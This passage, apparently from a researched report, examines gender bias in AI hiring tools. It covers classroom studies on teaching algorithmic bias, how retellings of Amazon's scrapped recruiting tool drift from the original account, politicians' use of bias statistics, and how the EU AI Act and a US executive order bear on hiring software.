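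The imaginary company is assumed to have hired the half of these applicants whose CVs score highest. CVs gain points for experience, membership of a tech club and the word "led", among other things, but sex is not part of the score. Students train a model to predict who was hired and use it to choose the best 50 candidates from new CVs. They then try to make the results fairer.

| Version of the model | Women among the top 50 |
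|---|---|
| All information, including sex | 4% |
| Sex removed | 6% |
| College clubs and years of experience removed | 10% |
| Trained on equal numbers of women and men | 34% |

The first two rows show how little deleting gender can help, since it adds just one woman to the list. The last row is harder to interpret without knowing who applied. If 80% of the applicants were still men, choosing 17 women and 33 men would give men an impact ratio of 0.49. If half the applicants were women, the women's ratio would be 0.52. The model would fail the four-fifths rule in both cases, disadvantaging men in the first and women in the second.

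Students also try Fairlearn, a Microsoft software library that can penalise a model during training for selecting women and men at different rates. Haughey and colleagues report that this resulted in hiring "47% of female candidates". Taken literally, this means that 47% of the women who applied were hired, which would be close to equal treatment because the original rule hired half of all applicants. The figure can't be compared with the percentages in the table, which give women's share of the chosen candidates.

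The adjusted model also chose many women whom the original rule had rejected. These choices count as errors by the usual measure, but Haughey and colleagues argue that the women were not really unqualified, because the rule rewarded things that men were more likely to have. This is a good subject for a class debate, since an employer might have a legitimate reason to want experience but would find it harder to justify preferring the word "led".

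Haughey and colleagues have used the lesson in graduate courses but have not yet measured what students learn. They plan to survey students before and after the class.

### Do pupils learn how bias arises?

The best evidence about learning comes from a Finnish study of 209 pupils in 12 fourth- and seventh-grade classes, *Enhancing children's understanding of algorithmic biases in and with text-to-image generative AI* (Vartiainen, Kahila and colleagues, 2024). The pupils attended three workshops of about two hours each. They first trained simple classifiers with their own pictures or sounds, then made apps with those classifiers. In the last workshop, researchers showed them AI-generated pictures of government leaders, all elderly white men, and of teachers, all young white women. The pupils then worked in small groups to generate their own pictures and look for bias. One group noticed that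 every firefighter was a man and suggested putting more photographs of women firefighters online.

Before the workshops, pupils had to explain why an image generator might show only boys when asked for football players. About a week after the last workshop, they answered a similar question about video gamers.

| Pupils' explanation | Before (196 answers) | After (194 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only a vague one | 76 | 46 |
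| People's prejudices or behaviour | 70 | 45 |
| The system's makers or users | 10 | 3 |
| The AI "thinks" or "believes" something | 26 | 15 |
| The data used to train the AI | 14 | 85 |

The share of pupils who mentioned training data rose from 7% to 44%. These pupils had learned something about the mechanism, because the question didn't mention data and they had to explain the cause in their own words. There was no comparison class, but seeing a similar question twice is unlikely to explain such a large rise. More than half the pupils still gave another explanation or none. Some of those answers were partly right, since people's belief that football is for boys may be one reason there are fewer pictures of girls playing it.

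In *Using explainability to help children understand Gender Bias in AI* (2021), Melsión and colleagues gave 78 children aged 10 to 14 an image classifier that highlighted the parts of a picture that had influenced its prediction. If such a classifier labelled someone a nurse because of their long hair, for example, it would highlight the hair. Using the classifier significantly improved the children's understanding of gender bias and their ability to recognise biased predictions. Highlighting shows which features a model responds to, but a teacher still has to explain why the model learned to respond to them.

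In *Exploring algorithmic bias through games*, Li (2025) tested a game with a story closer to the Amazon case. The player is a journalist investigating why a company that uses AI in recruitment keeps rejecting a highly qualified woman. The journalist questions a human resources manager, an engineer and the chief executive, and learns about biased past data and proxies. Forty-two university students rated their own knowledge before and after playing, and the average rating rose from 3.72 to 4.01 out of 5.

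This mostly measures how much the students thought they knew. About 84% correctly answered a factual question about proxies, but Li asked it only after the game, so nobody can tell how many already knew the answer.

The game may also have taught students that algorithms are no fairer than humans, though it gave no evidence for this. The share who disagreed that they trusted algorithms more than humans "because humans are more biased" rose from 36% before playing to 67% afterwards. A story about one biased tool is a reason to be cautious about software, but it doesn't show whether recruiters are better. In the trial by Avery and colleagues, AI scored women higher than recruiters did.

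None of these studies tested whether people could later spot bias in a real hiring tool. The Finnish pupils answered questions about pictures, so they might not recognise the same problem in a list of recommended job applicants.

### How the Amazon story changes in the retelling

Dastin described an experimental tool whose recommendations recruiters looked at but never relied on alone. Some later accounts present it as an ordinary part of Amazon's hiring. For example, Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* describes Amazon using it for about three years to select candidates. The table compares Dastin's account with five retellings, including Cross's *AI Bias Against Women Scales Existing Inequalities* (October 2026).

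| Account | Was it in use? | When did it end? | Why did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dastin | Experimental; recruiters saw its recommendations | By the start of 2017 | Executives lost hope; results were almost random |
| Goodman | Yes, until Amazon "stopped using" it | 2015 | Amazon could not fix the discrimination |
| Privacy International | Yes, to select candidates | Early 2017 | Amazon could not rule out new discrimination |
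| Haughey and colleagues | In development | 2017 | Amazon lost confidence in its fairness |
| Li | Yes | 2018 | Its discrimination had come to light |
| Cross | Implied | 2018 | No reason given |

The 2018 date probably comes from the October 2018 Reuters headline that Amazon "scraps" the tool. bad.technology's *Amazon AI Recruiting Tool Systematically Penalised Women's CVs for Five Years* counts from the start of the project to 2018. Think Marketing Magazine's *When AI Plays Favorites* (2025) says Amazon was testing the tool in 2018, although the team no longer existed by then. Goodman dates the end of the project too early, to 2015, the year Amazon noticed the problem.

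A wrong date can also mislead readers about why the project ended. The team had been gone for at least 21 months when Reuters broke the story, so readers who think Amazon scrapped the tool in 2018 may wrongly conclude that public pressure forced it to.

Accounts of why Amazon dropped the system were already changing on the day the news came out. According to Meyer's headline, Amazon killed it because the company couldn't stop it from discriminating against women. Goodman, Privacy International, Haughey and colleagues, Li and Cross all leave out the tool's poor recommendations for all kinds of jobs. Without that detail, readers can get the impression that the tool assessed applicants well except for its preference for men.

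The stated cause has changed too. Dastin said only that most of the CVs came from men, while Privacy International, Li and Cross say that Amazon had mostly hired men.

Some writers also add harm that Dastin did not report. Li writes that the tool kept many women from competing for jobs. *The Algorithmic Gender Bias*, part of a teaching series, describes the tool as "filtering out women" while also calling it experimental. Either claim could be true if recruiters relied heavily on its rankings, but there is no public evidence that they did.

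These examples are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often people get the story wrong. Haughey and colleagues got the date and the tool's status roughly right. Copying may make the errors harder to correct. Cross's article contains a stray note about repairing the page's HTML, which suggests an LLM helped write it. LLMs trained on such pages could repeat the wrong date to people who ask about the case.

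### What campaigners and politicians do with the evidence

Campaigners often combine several cases to argue that bias is widespread. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) covers six areas, from hiring and credit to healthcare and deepfakes, and argues that the same four mechanisms recur in all of them. It describes, for example, a lender whose model rated women as riskier borrowers than their repayments justified. An argument based on many cases can still hold if one of them is wrong. But a collection of harmful cases can't show how often AI systems treat women worse, because it leaves out tests that found no bias or a preference for women.

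Combining cases can also hide differences in the strength of the evidence. Sim's *AI Bias Locking Women Out of Tech Growth* describes a report by the Women and Work All-Party Parliamentary Group, an informal group of British MPs and peers. Sim's account presents both Amazon's tool and the "downgrading of women's LinkedIn posts" as examples of how AI reinforces inequality. Five people told Reuters that Amazon's tool marked women down, but LinkedIn denies that gender affects how widely posts are seen, and its users' tests can't establish whether it does.

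Statistics, like stories, can change as people repeat them. On 1 July 2026 the Labour MP Johanna Baxter told the House of Commons that AI recruitment tools "often favour male names almost five times more than female names", according to Hansard's *Women in Tech Taskforce* (2026). Baxter named no source, but her figure closely matches Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 experiment, in which men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% of tests and women's names in 11.1%, a ratio of 4.7.

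If that is the source, "five times more" compares the number of tests each gender won, 14 against three. It doesn't measure how strongly any model favoured men. Employers were also not known to use the models tested. Several later experiments with chat models found a preference for women.

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, did not question the figure. She replied that bias in technology "highlights why we need more women building it", and mentioned a new programme for girls aged 12 and 13. Amazon's models would have learned the same patterns from the same CVs whoever had written the code, though a development team with more women might notice a problem sooner.

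A witness to another parliamentary inquiry overstated the evidence. According to a UK Parliament transcript, the witness told a Commons committee that AI recruitment tools "have been proven to explicitly discriminate" against women's CVs. Researchers have shown this for some models and some jobs, but they have also found models that favour women or treat men and women almost equally.

### Is it a mistake to rely on one famous case?

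The main argument for using the Amazon case is that it makes a hidden process easy to see. Applicants rarely know that software has scored them, let alone why, but anyone can understand that losing points for captaining a women's chess club is unfair. A teacher can use that example to explain proxies in a few minutes, without mathematics. Singapore Polytechnic's *AI's hiring practices need a human touch* (2026) calls the case a landmark example. The case's lesson about proxies remains sound even if someone gets the project's closing date wrong.

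The case also gives campaigners specific changes to ask for. Goodman used it to argue that regulators should examine software, applicant pools and hiring outcomes together. Goodman also wanted the EEOC to explain to employers how to test their tools, and wanted the law changed so that researchers who test job sites no longer risk prosecution. These changes would also help reveal bias against men or ethnic minorities.

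The Amazon case is less useful for checking a current tool. An employer who knows only that case may look for bias against women and miss a penalty for men applying to be nurses. The employer may also assume that bias comes from past hiring decisions, and so overlook an advert auction in which reaching women costs more. Amazon's engineers could neutralise particular words in their models, but an LLM has no simple list of words to edit.

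Hiring software has also become more concentrated. Amazon built its tool for its own use, but Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023, more than 60% of the 100 largest US companies used software from a single vendor, HireVue. A fault in a shared product could affect applicants at many companies. Bommasani and colleagues also found that the most widespread disparities in the records they studied were racial, which a story only about gender could lead people to overlook.

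These are good reasons not to use the case alone, but they don't justify dropping it. A teacher could follow it with a case of bias that favours women. The scoring rule in the Duke lesson is adjustable, so students could invent a hospital that has mostly hired women as nurses and see the model give men lower scores. They would learn the same mechanism without concluding that software always favours men.

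### Hiring tools in the EU's AI Act

The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, warns that systems used in recruitment "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, for example against women". People usually draw the same lesson from the Amazon case, but the Act doesn't mention Amazon's tool, and the wording doesn't prove that the case influenced the law. Barocas and Selbst had given the same warning before Reuters published its report.

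The EU AI Act classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, including those that place targeted job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It imposes duties on developers and employers even if no one has complained. Developers must examine their data for possible bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Employers must assign people to oversee the system and tell applicants that they are using it.

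It is less clear whether the rule on targeted job adverts covers Facebook's ad delivery, because Meta designed that system for all kinds of adverts. The Dutch and French decisions against Meta relied on equality law, so they don't depend on whether that rule applies.

Whether the Act would have covered Amazon's tool depends on whether it was used in real recruitment, which retellings often get wrong. The Act exempts research and development before a system goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The exemption would probably have applied if the tool was never used outside development, but not if recruiters used its recommendations to search for real candidates in the EU, as Dastin's sources suggest. The "much-watered down version" that Amazon reportedly kept for removing duplicate profiles might still be exempt, because the Act gives detecting duplicate applications as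 an example of a narrow task that need not count as high-risk.

According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties for employers and developers until 2 December 2027.

### The American order on disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. It directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, and aims to eliminate liability for it as far as possible. According to the order, the risk of being sued forces employers to consider race in their decisions, contrary to equal treatment.

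The order applies to discrimination law in general, but it matters especially for software, where intent is hard to prove. In a 2018 commentary on Amazon, Goodman relied on disparate impact, arguing that a tool that disproportionately rejects women is illegal whether or not anyone intended it.

Supporters of the order can point out that unequal results don't always mean unfair treatment. Women and men may differ in experience or the jobs they want, and an employer could be tempted to adjust scores by gender to avoid a lawsuit. But disparate-impact law already lets an employer defend a practice that is job-related and necessary for the business.

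An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so a woman rejected by a biased hiring tool could still bring a disparate-impact claim herself. She would first have to find out that the tool existed, then obtain enough records to show that it rejected women more often than men. Federal investigators could have demanded those records on her behalf.
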